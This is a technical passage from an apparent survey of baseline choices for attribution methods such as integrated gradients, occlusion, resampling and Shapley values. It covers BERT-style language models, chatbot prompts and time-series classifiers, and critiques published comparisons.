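Enguehard expects [MASK] to be about equally close to every word because it replaces many different words during training. He infers both claims from the training procedure, though anyone with the model could measure the distances. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, also prefer [MASK], but they suspect that training does alter the [PAD] vector.

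### Moving one word at a time

Enguehard has a second objection, which concerns the path. Integrated gradients moves all the words from the baseline at once, so the points along the way are whole sentences of half-formed words, whose meaning may have little to do with the original. His method, sequential integrated gradients (SIG), moves one word and keeps the others fixed. For word i, the baseline is the original sentence with only that word masked:

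$$\bar{x}^i = (x_1, \ldots, \text{[MASK]}, \ldots, x_m)$$

The score for entry j of the word's embedding is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\bar{x}^i + \alpha(x - \bar{x}^i)\big)}{\partial x_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

He adds up the entries for each word and divides by the norm of all the scores.

Completeness holds separately for each word:

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x) = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^i)$$

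The right-hand side is the occlusion score for word i with [MASK] as the replacement. The path affects only how the credit is split among the embedding's entries, and summing them removes that effect. So an analyst who wants one score per word can skip the integral. For a 25-word sentence, occlusion needs 26 runs of the model, while SIG with 50 steps needs 1,250 gradient calculations. The equation also contradicts a claim in the paper's appendix that SIG can score two identical words differently even if they play the same part in the model.

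SIG therefore shares the weaknesses of occlusion. If a review contains both "wonderful" and "superb", masking either may leave the prediction unchanged, so both words score low. The model may also infer a masked word from its neighbours, as with "coffin" after "put the nail in the", so the word itself adds little. The scores also no longer sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the sentence and for an all-[MASK] baseline.

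Enguehard tested the method on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, each trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One of his measures is comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's confidence after masking the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores. A larger fall indicates a better attribution.

| Reviews | Model | Integrated gradients, [PAD] | Integrated gradients, [MASK] | SIG, [PAD] | SIG, [MASK] |
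|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.466 | 0.473 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.398 | 0.440 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.585 | 0.564 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 0.169 | 0.441 | 0.291 | 0.404 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.117 | 0.302 | 0.352 | 0.364 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.341 | 0.378 | 0.331 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | RoBERTa | 0.151 | 0.354 | 0.318 | 0.361 |
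| Rotten Tomatoes | BERT | 0.201 | 0.307 | 0.360 | 0.390 |

Switching from [PAD] to [MASK] improved integrated gradients in all nine cases, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.9. SIG changed much less, except on RoBERTa with the IMDB reviews. SIG's average lead over integrated gradients across the nine cases was 0.20 with [PAD] and 0.03 with [MASK]. Changing the baseline therefore achieves most of the gain that SIG offers over integrated gradients with [PAD], without extra computation.

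The ranking of two other methods also depended on the baseline. Sanyal and Ren proposed discretized integrated gradients (DIG), which bends the path to pass close to real words, and reported that it beat the straight path. In Enguehard's tests, DIG did better than the straight path on comprehensiveness in all nine cases with [PAD] and worse in all nine with [MASK].

His results on a second measure, log-odds, are harder to compare between the two tokens. Gradient-times-input uses neither token, so its results should not depend on which one the other methods use. Its comprehensiveness for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes is 0.143 both times, but its log-odds score goes from −0.806 to −0.438. The log-odds test itself apparently changed along with the baseline, perhaps because it replaces removed words with the baseline token.

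SIG is slow on long texts because it repeats the calculation for every word. On one graphics processor, the SST2 sentences took about an hour per model, but 2,000 IMDB reviews took five days for BERT. Enguehard recommends using fewer steps for long texts. On BERT with SST2, SIG with 10 steps had a comprehensiveness of 0.373, compared with 0.352 for integrated gradients with 250 steps, which takes about the same amount of computation.

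### A path close to real words

Sinha Roy and Kundu kept Sanyal and Ren's idea but wanted the path to stay evenly spaced and near the straight line. Their method, uniform discretized integrated gradients (UDIG), works as follows:

1. Place evenly spaced points on the line from [MASK] to the word.
2. For each point, look up the nearest words in the vocabulary and choose one of them as an anchor.
3. Adjust the anchor until each of its entries lies between the baseline's value and the word's value.
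4. Compute the gradient at each adjusted anchor, multiply it by the step to the next one, and add up the products.

The third step lets the sum approximate an integral, but it partly undoes the second step because an adjusted anchor usually no longer corresponds to a word.

They also checked the model's output at the two candidate baselines, following the advice that it should be near zero:

| Baseline | 1 token | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
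|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All [MASK] | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| All [PAD] | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

[MASK] meets the requirement much better than [PAD] for texts of 25 tokens or more. Neither meets it for very short texts, so checking a single length isn't enough. Sinha Roy and Kundu don't name the model. Its outputs can't be probabilities, because several exceed 1. If they are the logits of a two-class model, a value near zero means the prediction is undecided, not that its probability is near zero.

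UDIG matched or beat both integrated gradients and DIG on comprehensiveness in every test on film reviews. But the comparison appears to mix two changes. For DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, the paper's three scores for integrated gradients are identical to those that Enguehard reported with [PAD], and for SST2 they nearly match. UDIG was therefore probably competing against a [PAD] baseline while using [MASK] itself. Setting the two papers side by side gives a rough idea of what the path contributed:

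| Reviews and model | Integrated gradients, Sinha Roy and Kundu | UDIG, [MASK] | Integrated gradients, [MASK], Enguehard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.248 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.209 | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | 0.208 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.307 |

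The straight line from [MASK] has higher comprehensiveness in all six rows. The two papers sampled different IMDB reviews and may have differed in other details, so this isn't a controlled test. Still, it suggests that the new baseline, rather than the detour through the vocabulary, produced UDIG's gains. On questions about a passage of text, where the program masked half the tokens, UDIG's lead over integrated gradients was only about 0.01.

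The detour also adds numerical error. The median gap between the sum of UDIG's scores and the change in output was 15% to 31%. This is smaller than DIG's gap, which reached 110% in one test, but well above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues aim for.

### Models that generate text

Most current chatbots run on autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it. These models generally have no [MASK] token, because their training never hides a word in the middle of a text. Enguehard advises using [PAD] instead for GPT-2, an early autoregressive model, while Sinha Roy and Kundu accept either [PAD] or the zero vector for GPT models.

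In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that autoregressive models have no equivalent of a learned [MASK] baseline, because they were never trained to treat zeros or padding as an absence of information. They consider this a reason to build a different kind of model. Their 8-billion-parameter Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, which starts from [MASK] tokens and fills them in over several steps. Training splits each text into blocks and masks a random share of each block, from none to all of it. The model thus learns that [MASK] means "no information at this position", and they use it as the baseline for integrated gradients.

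Madsen and colleagues argue for the [MASK] baseline from how Steerling-8B was trained, and the argument is sound for the baseline itself. It even implies that the baseline suits Steerling-8B better than BERT, which was trained with most of each text visible and so almost never received a sentence made only of [MASK]. But they go too far when they describe the whole path as made up of states from training, because the model was never trained on blends of [MASK] and words. Only occlusion with [MASK] avoids these blends. Madsen and his co-authors work for Guide Labs, the company that built the model.

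*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies a masked baseline to the prompt alone. At each step t of the generation, the scores sum to

$$F_t(X_t, C) - F_t(X_t, \varnothing)$$

where Xₜ is the partly generated text, C is the prompt, ∅ is the same prompt fully masked, and F measures how strongly the model favours the tokens it has chosen. The generated text is the same in both terms, so the difference isolates the effect of the prompt. A negative score means that a prompt token pushed the model away from those choices.

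Direct comparisons of baselines for autoregressive models are hard to find, and zero remains common. *Noiser* (2025), which proposes another attribution method for large language models, uses all-zero embeddings when it runs integrated gradients for comparison. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which studies what makes two Phi-3 models classify a text as part of a test or as real use, also uses all-zero embeddings for integrated gradients.

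Two papers disagree about how well integrated gradients works. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that the path from a zero baseline passes through inputs far from those a language model was trained on. Nearly all the attribution fell on the first few tokens, with a roughly exponential decline after them. The paper explains this by attention sinks, the tendency of many language models to direct much of their attention to the earliest tokens regardless of content, and concludes that integrated gradients performs poorly for large language models. *GrAInS* (2025) uses attributions to find the tokens that matter for steering a model's behaviour. It found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, and it describes the baseline as a masked or zero embedding.

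The two results can both be right. *GrAInS* ranks integrated gradients above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, but all three could perform poorly. *Jacobian Scopes* identifies a problem with starting from zero, which a baseline made of real tokens might not share. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of steering language models, uses something close to such a baseline, the embedding of a single space. A space is a token from the model's training data, though a long run of them may resemble code or a blank form. But *AxBench* explains the model's intermediate representations and takes its baseline from the embedding layer, so the path starts from a vector that the intermediate layer may never produce.

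With any of these vectors, the analyst also has to decide which tokens to replace. The Phi-3 study wraps each text in instructions to give a one-word verdict. Its baseline sets the whole input to zero, and the scores of the instructions are discarded afterwards. The text is therefore compared with an input that has no instructions either, so nothing prompts the model to give a verdict. Keeping the instructions in the baseline would compare the text with a blank in the same prompt. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) does this on a smaller scale with RoBERTa. Its baseline can use zeros, [MASK], [PAD] or the average of all the model's input embeddings, but the tokens that mark the start and end of the sentence keep their own embeddings and so score exactly zero.

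## Replacing words with the unknown token

Occlusion gives the model only whole tokens, so it avoids the interpolated embeddings of integrated gradients, which may not correspond to any word. The analyst still has to choose a replacement for each occluded word. A common choice is [UNK], the token for unknown words, on the reasoning that an unknown word is close to no word at all.

The unknown token, [UNK], comes from models with word-level vocabularies. Such a model has a fixed list of words, for instance the 20,000 most frequent in its training texts, and the program replaces every other word, including rare names, misspellings and slang, with [UNK]. [UNK] therefore appears often in the training data, and the model learns a vector for it from the sentences where rare words occurred.

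Most language models since BERT split rare words into pieces instead of replacing them with an unknown token. This helps a model represent words with the same root or a similar spelling in similar ways (Harbecke, 2021, *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*). It also leaves very few words unknown. BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens includes single letters, so [UNK] appears only when a word contains a character missing from the vocabulary, such as an unusual emoji, and this rarely happens in ordinary English prose. RoBERTa and GPT-2 build words out of bytes, the units in which computers store text, so they can spell out any text. RoBERTa's vocabulary still includes an unknown token, but no training text produces it.

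### A token with a meaning of its own

Suppose a sentiment model adds up one weight per word, with +2 for "good", −2 for "dull" and 0 for neutral words such as "film". Suppose also that [UNK] has a weight of −1, because angry reviewers in the training data made more spelling mistakes. Replacing a word with [UNK] changes the output by the difference between the two weights, so the word's score is its own weight plus 1:

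| Word | Weight | Score if [UNK] weighs −1 | Score if [UNK] weighs +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| "film" | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| "dull" | −2 | −1 | −3 |

When [UNK] has a weight of −1, "film" seems to matter as much as "dull", and the scores for a review of 20 neutral words sum to +20 even though the model's output is 0. The scores still rank the words in the right order, and an analyst who knew the weight of [UNK] could correct them by subtracting 1 from each. In a real network, the effect of [UNK] depends on the words around it, so no single correction works.

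If [UNK] is almost untrained, its weight is mostly its random starting value. Two training runs could give every real word the same weight but leave [UNK] at −1 in one model and +1 in the other. The two models would make the same prediction for every review, yet "film" would count as praise in one explanation and as criticism in the other.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) make this argument with [MASK] in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words by sentiment. Replacing the word always produces the same input, a lone [MASK], which was not in the sentiment training data. Every explanation then depends on a prediction that the data did little to determine. They call such explanations "socially misaligned" because readers expect the scores to reflect what the model learned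 from data, but the scores partly reflect the random seed and the designer's settings.

Hase and his co-authors prefer this argument to an older objection that nobody can tell whether the output fell because information was lost or because the input was unusual. They reply that for one trained model there is no need to separate these explanations, since the replacement caused the fall. Their argument is stronger because it identifies which influences on a score are unwanted. It applies even more strongly to [UNK] in BERT than to [MASK], because [MASK] had a role in BERT's original training.

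### Leaving a gap or closing it

Replacing a word with [UNK] keeps its position, so the model can still tell that a word was there. The resulting sentence may be odd in ways that affect the output. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example of a model that correctly rates "It's a masterpiece." as positive but rates any ungrammatical text as negative. Replacing "masterpiece" with [UNK] or deleting it lowers the positive score, but so would removing many other words. Nearly every word of a positive review would then seem important, and hardly any word of a negative one, regardless of what the words mean.

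Deletion also moves the remaining words and shortens the text. If a model averages its word weights instead of adding them, "The film is good" has an average of 2/4 = 0.5. Deleting "the" raises the average to 2/3, so "the" gets a score of −1/6 although its weight is 0. Replacing it with a placeholder of weight 0 would leave the average at 0.5 and give the correct score of 0.

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, prefer replacing a word with [UNK] to deleting it, because deletion changes the attention between the remaining words more. Attention is the weight a transformer gives one token when it processes another. In their example sentence, the attention from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. It rose to 0.12 when they deleted the "is" between the two words, but only to 0.08 when they replaced "is" with [UNK]. They also reject [MASK], arguing that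 a model trained to fill [MASK] with fitting words will partly restore the missing word, which makes that word's importance score too small.

The point about position is sound, but Mylonas and colleagues also assume that [UNK] itself has no influence on the output, and the example shows only that it disturbs the other words less. They used BERT and DistilBERT, for which [UNK] is a very rare token. Their objection to [MASK] may also apply to [UNK], since a transformer can use the neighbours of any placeholder to guess what belongs there.

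### Words suggested by a language model

Two groups proposed in 2020 to fill the gap with real words. A masked language model such as BERT reads the sentence with the word hidden and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of belonging there. The score of word i for class c is then

$$r_c(x_i) = f_c(x) - \sum_{\hat{x}_i} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(\hat{x}_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f_c(x_{\setminus i}, \hat{x}_i)$$

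where x∖ᵢ is the text without word i, x̂ᵢ is a candidate replacement, p_LM is the language model's probability for it, and f_c is the output of the classifier under study. The baseline is a whole distribution of sentences, as in expected gradients, but the words around the gap determine the distribution.

Harbecke and Alt estimated the sum from 100 draws per word, using BERT to generate the replacements and RoBERTa as the classifier. In the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", only resampling made "forced" important. Replacements such as "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful" cut the probability of a negative review to below 0.1%, while "cold" and "old" left it near 100%. Deleting "forced" leaves a review that is still clearly negative, so deletion assigns the word little importance.

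For each sentence, they then measured how closely each method's scores correlated with those from resampling, and averaged the correlations. The tasks were to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA).

| Method compared with resampling | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
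| [UNK] | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The low correlations for CoLA make sense, because removing a word often breaks the grammar that the classifier is judging, while a resampled word usually fits. But a low correlation shows only that the methods differ. Harbecke and Alt concede that there is no general test of which explanation is right. They also concede that a language model can produce words that are grammatical but make no sense for the task.

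Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, tried to show that resampling is better. One of their examples is the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." The classifier gave this review a 97.9% chance of being positive, which fell to 89.0% when [PAD] replaced the comma but only to 97.7% when the word "a" did. Their scores are differences in base-2 log-odds, so the comma scores 2.5 with [PAD] and 0.1 with "a". Readers wouldn't consider the comma important, so most of the 2.5 probably reflects how unusual the input is with [PAD] in it.

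For speed, they left out candidate words with a probability below 0.00001. Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053 with resampling and 0.175 with [PAD]. They also ran a deletion test on 700 film reviews, replacing up to 20% of the tokens with words drawn from BERT, starting with the highest-scored tokens. Resampling did best, with the lowest area under the output curve (0.497, compared with 0.517 for [UNK] and 0.528 for [PAD]). They left out [MASK] because it had not appeared in the classifiers' training, an objection that applies almost as well to [UNK] with BERT's vocabulary.

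### Predictable words

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, repeated the experiment and noticed that the test and the winning method both used BERT to replace words. They added plain deletion as a competitor and ran the test twice, once with words from BERT and once with the words simply deleted. Besides film reviews, they used e-SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Lower is better:

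| Data and test | Resampling | [PAD] | [UNK] | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, words from BERT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.507 |
| SST-2, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.437 | 0.446 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI, words from BERT | 0.282 | 0.324 | 0.364 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.280 | 0.374 | 0.251 |

Resampling and deletion each did best in the two tests that used the same method. The table also gives little support to the preference for [UNK]. [PAD] did better than [UNK] in all four rows, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues had found, and deletion did better than [UNK] in three.

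To avoid this bias, Pham and colleagues removed the highest-scored words from every training review and trained new classifiers on what was left. The lower the new accuracy, the better the scores had identified the useful words. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy was 74.6% using deletion scores, 76.2% using resampling scores and 89.2% using random selection. The difference between deletion and resampling was significant here (p = 0.037) but not in the other five comparisons. If the six comparisons were independent, at least one p-value that small would occur by chance about one time in five. The result supports the paper's claim that there is no evidence for resampling, but it isn't good evidence for deletion either. Deletion scores also agreed better than resampling scores with the words people had highlighted as important, though those highlights don't show which words a classifier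 uses.

Pham and colleagues explain the disappointing results by pointing out that BERT often puts the original word back. Its first choice was the original word for 49% of tokens in the film reviews, 59% in e-SNLI and 65% in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task with much longer texts. If BERT gives the original word a probability of ℓ, that share of the sum cancels and the score becomes

$$r_c(x_i) = (1-\ell)\,\big(f_c(x) - \bar{f}_c\big)$$

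where f̄_c is the classifier's average output with the other candidates. In the cases where BERT's first choice was right, ℓ averaged between 0.81 and 0.86. At 0.81 the score cannot exceed 0.19, even if every other word would take the output from 1 to 0. BERT is 99.97% certain of "hot" in "hot air balloons", so that word can score at most 0.0003. Its score stayed near zero when they gave the classifier's last layer random weights, and would have done so for any classifier.

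The limit of 0.19 applies to differences in probability, but input marginalisation uses log-odds. If the classifier's output is 0.99 and every other candidate would make it 0, a word with ℓ = 0.81 gets a high log-odds score of 4.6. The same calculation gives 0.04 for "hot". On the log-odds scale, the problem is therefore serious only for words that BERT is almost sure of.

Whether the near-zero score for "hot" is a fault depends on what the score is for. Harbecke and Alt describe their score as the value of the information a word adds, and "hot" adds almost nothing to a sentence that already contains "air balloons". But "hot" would also score near zero for a classifier that looked only for that word, so an analyst searching for such a shortcut would miss it. The dispute resembles the one over whether Shapley values should condition on the features that are present.

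Leaving the original word out of the sum would help, since on the probability scale it divides the score by 1 − ℓ. Pham and colleagues reject this remedy because the remaining candidates are so unlikely that they make the text unnatural again. That is true for "hot", but at ℓ = 0.81 the other candidates share a probability of 0.19, and many of them will fit the sentence.

### Texts full of [UNK]

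Unnatural text matters less when only one word is missing. In the same paper, deleting a single token lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while hiding about half the words at a time, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Filling LIME's gaps with BERT's first choice improved its results in the retraining test, where lower accuracy is better. With 30% of the words deleted, the new classifiers reached 70.8% accuracy instead of 77.5%. However, agreement with human highlights fell slightly.

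Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, studied how the internal vectors that BERT and RoBERTa produce for a whole text change as more of its tokens are replaced with [UNK]. For film reviews, which averaged 12 tokens, replacing two was enough to move these vectors far from those of real reviews. In one example, the classifier labelled a phrase about "beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with 99% confidence. Replacing the three highest-scored words reduced this to 72%. When "words" was the only word left among the [UNK] tokens, confidence was back at 95%.

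Such texts affect a popular way of scoring explanations, called fidelity or faithfulness. Crothers and colleagues calculate it as follows:

1. Score the tokens of a text, in their case with integrated gradients from a zero baseline.
2. Replace the tokens with [UNK] one by one, starting with the highest-scored, until the predicted class changes.
3. Record the share of tokens replaced, counting it as 100% if the class never changes.
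4. Average this share over all texts and subtract it from 1.

Some researchers have used such scores to compare models, and one study concluded that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT. The sentiment model with the added weights shows why this is unsafe. Suppose a positive review contains one "good" and nine neutral words, and a negative review contains one "dull" and nine neutral words. If [UNK] weighs −1, replacing "good" changes the output from +2 to −1. The class changes after a tenth of the words are replaced, so the review contributes 0.9. Replacing "dull" moves the negative review from −2 to −1, and each further [UNK] lowers the output again, so the class never changes and the review contributes 0. If [UNK] weighs +1, the two results swap. On a test set with nine positive reviews for every negative one, the model with weight −1 has a fidelity of 0.81 and the model with weight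 +1 has 0.09, although the models make the same predictions on every real review and the explanations rank the words correctly for both.

The measurements on real models show gaps of the same kind. F1 is a measure of accuracy, and all figures are percentages:

| | Film reviews | Wikipedia comments | Civil Comments | Climate tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, BERT | 91.0 | 90.3 | 83.6 | 65.0 |
| F1, RoBERTa | 92.0 | 90.7 | 83.0 | 74.6 |
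| Fidelity, BERT | 49.1 | 30.4 | 10.3 | 67.8 |
| Fidelity, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 11.8 | 5.0 | 72.2 |
| Class never changed, BERT | 35.0 | 9.0 | 88.0 | 5.5 |
| Class never changed, RoBERTa | 35.5 | 86.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 |

BERT and RoBERTa were about equally accurate at classifying the Wikipedia comments as toxic or harmless, but BERT's fidelity was more than twice as high, even though it handled missing words worse. About 91% of the comments are harmless, and replacing words with [UNK] can't make a harmless comment toxic. RoBERTa kept its prediction for 86% of the comments, however many words were replaced. BERT changed its prediction for 91% of the comments, so it must have classified most harmless comments as toxic at some stage as more of their words were replaced.

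The average also doesn't show that the models differ in the opposite direction on comments whose class changed. If the rows of the table describe the same comments, RoBERTa's 11.8 comes entirely from the 14% that changed class. Those comments changed after only about 16% of the tokens had been replaced on average, compared with about 67% for BERT.

Crothers and colleagues conclude that fidelity measures sensitivity to masking and is suitable for comparing explanations of one model, but not for comparing models. Training on deliberately altered texts made the scores still harder to interpret, because it raised BERT's fidelity on unaltered Civil Comments from 10% to between 32% and 81%, depending on the alteration method. Even within one model the comparison isn't neutral, because the results in *Double Trouble* suggest that a test with [UNK] will favour scores computed with [UNK].

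### Training the model on the gaps

Hase and colleagues propose making texts with replaced tokens familiar to the model by training on them. Their method, counterfactual training, adds a copy of every text in a training batch. Each copy has the original label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random because real explanations would be too slow to compute during training. Across six data sets, accuracy on the test texts fell by 0.7 percentage points on average, and the models became much more robust to missing words.

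The method addresses both the untrained token and texts made of many copies of it. When almost nothing is left of a review, the best a model can do is give each class a probability equal to its frequency in the data. A text made only of unknown tokens should then give roughly the average prediction, which is a meaningful reference. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the random seed no longer influences this prediction, but the data now have some influence on it.

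The method doubles the size of every batch, and a model already in use would have to be retrained. The explanations would then describe a different model, as in the ResNet-50 example with blacked-out squares. Developers who intend to explain a classifier can use the method when they first train it.

Hase and colleagues also compared ways of removing a word without special training. Besides deletion, a zero vector, a special token and averaging over likely words, they tried changing the attention mask so that the transformer ignores a token without moving the others. This needs no placeholder vector, similar to leaving out image squares in a vision transformer. They found that some replacements are closer to a model's training data than others, but that counterfactual training helped far more than the choice of replacement.

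### Replacements in prompts

The tokenizers of most current chatbots can encode any text, so these models are not trained with [UNK]. Users can instead rewrite part of the prompt to make a baseline. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe tools for this in Captum, Meta's open-source library of attribution methods. They warn that deleting tokens or replacing them with padding can produce unnatural text, and recommend a baseline that fits the context, such as the name of another city in place of the original.

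Their example prompt is about Dave, a lawyer who lives in Palm Coast, FL, and ends with "His personal interests include". The analyst marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as features and gives each an alternative, for instance Sarah, Seattle, WA, doctor and Her. Whole phrases are better features than tokens here, because replacing only "Palm" would produce a city that doesn't exist. Captum then computes Shapley values for the log-probability of a chosen continuation:

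| Feature | "golf" | "hiking" | "cooking" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

The scores for "golf" sum to 3.13. If these are natural logarithms, the original details make "golf" about 23 times as likely as the alternatives do. Miglani and colleagues suggest that the model may be biased, because "Dave" and "His" have scores that favour golf and count against cooking.

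Each score is relative to the alternative that replaces the original text. Palm Coast gets credit for golf when compared with cities like Seattle, and would probably get less when compared with another Florida resort. Captum can therefore draw the alternatives from a list, for example of common first names, so that the result depends less on a single choice. Shapley values also require prompts that mix original words with alternatives, and some of these are unnatural even when every alternative is natural alone, such as Palm Coast in Washington State or Sarah with "His". Miglani and colleagues suggest treating such pairs as one feature, which avoids the mismatch but gives up separate scores for the two parts.

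A prompt can sometimes still be natural after part of it is left out. In a second example, a prompt shows the model four solved cases and then asks it to classify a film review. The baseline is the same prompt without the solved cases, which a user might well write. All four cases got negative scores, meaning they made the model less confident in the correct answer, "Positive".

Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use an empty prompt as the "no-information" reference. They divide the prompt into parts, such as sentences, and run the model on every combination of them. They score each whole reply by its similarity to the reply to the full prompt, rather than scoring the probability of a fixed continuation. An empty string is a valid input, as they point out, but a chatbot may answer it with a greeting or a question. The attribution scores then show how far each part of the prompt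 moves the reply from that greeting or question towards the reply to the full prompt.

A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and the Shapley values may then not add up as completeness requires. With two parts, a and b, the sum of the Shapley values adds half the result for a alone and also subtracts half of it. These halves cancel only if both come from the same reply. Naudot and colleagues restore completeness by storing the first result for each combination and reusing it. Each stored result is still a single random draw, so the scores may change when the analyst repeats the whole calculation, even though they add up exactly each time. Averaging several replies per combination makes the scores more stable, but ten parts already require 1,024 different prompts, each run several times.

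## The all-zero time series

A time series is a list of readings in time order, such as an appliance's power use minute by minute. Programs that explain time-series models often fill missing readings with zeros. In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) tested whether zeros carry no information. They trained ROCKET, a fast and accurate classifier, on each of 49 two-class data sets and then ran it on an all-zero series. In 42 of the 49 cases, it gave one of the classes a probability above 0.95.

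An input without information should leave a classifier undecided, or at most leaning towards the more common class. Suppose a classifier distinguishes kettles from fridges by their power use and gives the all-zero series a 97% chance of being a fridge. By completeness, the attributions for a fridge recognised with 99% confidence sum to 0.02, because the baseline already scores 0.97 for that class. For a kettle recognised with 99% confidence, they sum to 0.96, because the baseline scores 0.03.

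ROCKET's design probably contributes to this confidence. It slides thousands of random filters over a series and records, among other things, the share of positions where each filter's output is positive. On a row of zeros, a filter gives the same output everywhere, so the share is either 0 or 1, whereas real series mostly give values in between. The linear classifier that uses these shares therefore has to extrapolate. Le Nguyen and Ifrim don't report how often ROCKET was equally confident about real series or random noise, so the test shows that zero isn't neutral, but not that zero is worse than other artificial inputs.

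### Zero after z-normalisation

Another cause is z-normalisation, the same rescaling that turns zero from black into grey in photographs, but with each series' own mean and standard deviation. Every series then has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For six power readings of (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0), the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.24:

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 | Reading 6 |
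|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After z-normalisation | −0.45 | −0.45 | 2.24 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| All-zero baseline, converted back to power | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After rescaling, "off" is −0.45, and zero means average consumption. An all-zero baseline therefore describes an appliance that runs steadily at 1 unit.

Take a model that detects a spike at the third reading by comparing it with its neighbours:

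f(z) = z₃ − ½(z₂ + z₄).

The model's output is 2.68 for this series and 0 for any flat series. With the all-zero baseline, integrated gradients assigns 2.24 to the spike and 0.22 to each neighbour, so two readings taken while the appliance was off receive about a sixth of the attribution. With a flat baseline of −0.45, the spike receives all 2.68. Both baselines meet the requirement of a zero output, but only the second represents the appliance switched off.

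When each series is z-normalised separately, no single number can represent "off" across the data set, because each series has its own mean and standard deviation. In the series (0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6), where 0 means "off", that value becomes −2.24. The all-zero series can't result from z-normalisation, because its standard deviation is 0 instead of 1.

Replacing readings before normalisation causes a different problem. In (0, 0, 6, 0, 3, 0), the smaller peak has a normalised value of 0.65. If an analyst sets the 6 to 0 and normalises again, the smaller peak rises to 2.24, and the normalised values of all the other readings change too.

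Zero can be a reasonable baseline when it is the average of the data. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of attribution methods for time series, standardises its data to a mean of zero and so uses an all-zero series as the baseline. This series is uninformative with respect to the data, in Tan's sense, but a network can still classify it confidently. One test started from zeros and restored the highest-scored readings until the predictions matched the original ones. On an anomaly-detection data set, all twelve methods reached 90% agreement after restoring 1% of the readings. Mercier and colleagues conclude that a few readings are enough. Another possible explanation is that most of the series were normal and the network already classified the all-zero series as normal.

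### Explanation spaces

Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, keep zero as the baseline and change the way the series is written, so that zero has a clearer meaning. They choose a reversible transformation F, such as a Fourier transform, and put its inverse in front of the trained model M:

$$M'(z) = M\big(F^{-1}(z)\big), \qquad z = F(x)$$

The new model M′ makes the same predictions as M but takes the transformed series as its input. Any attribution method can then score the transformed features without retraining. Rezaei and Liu use five such spaces:

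- Min-zero space subtracts the lowest value from every reading and stores that value in an extra entry. The power series becomes (0, 0, 2.68, 0, 0, 0), with −0.45 stored at the end, so a reading of zero means "off" again.
- Difference space records the first reading and then each change from one reading to the next. Zero means no change, which suits movements and heartbeats.
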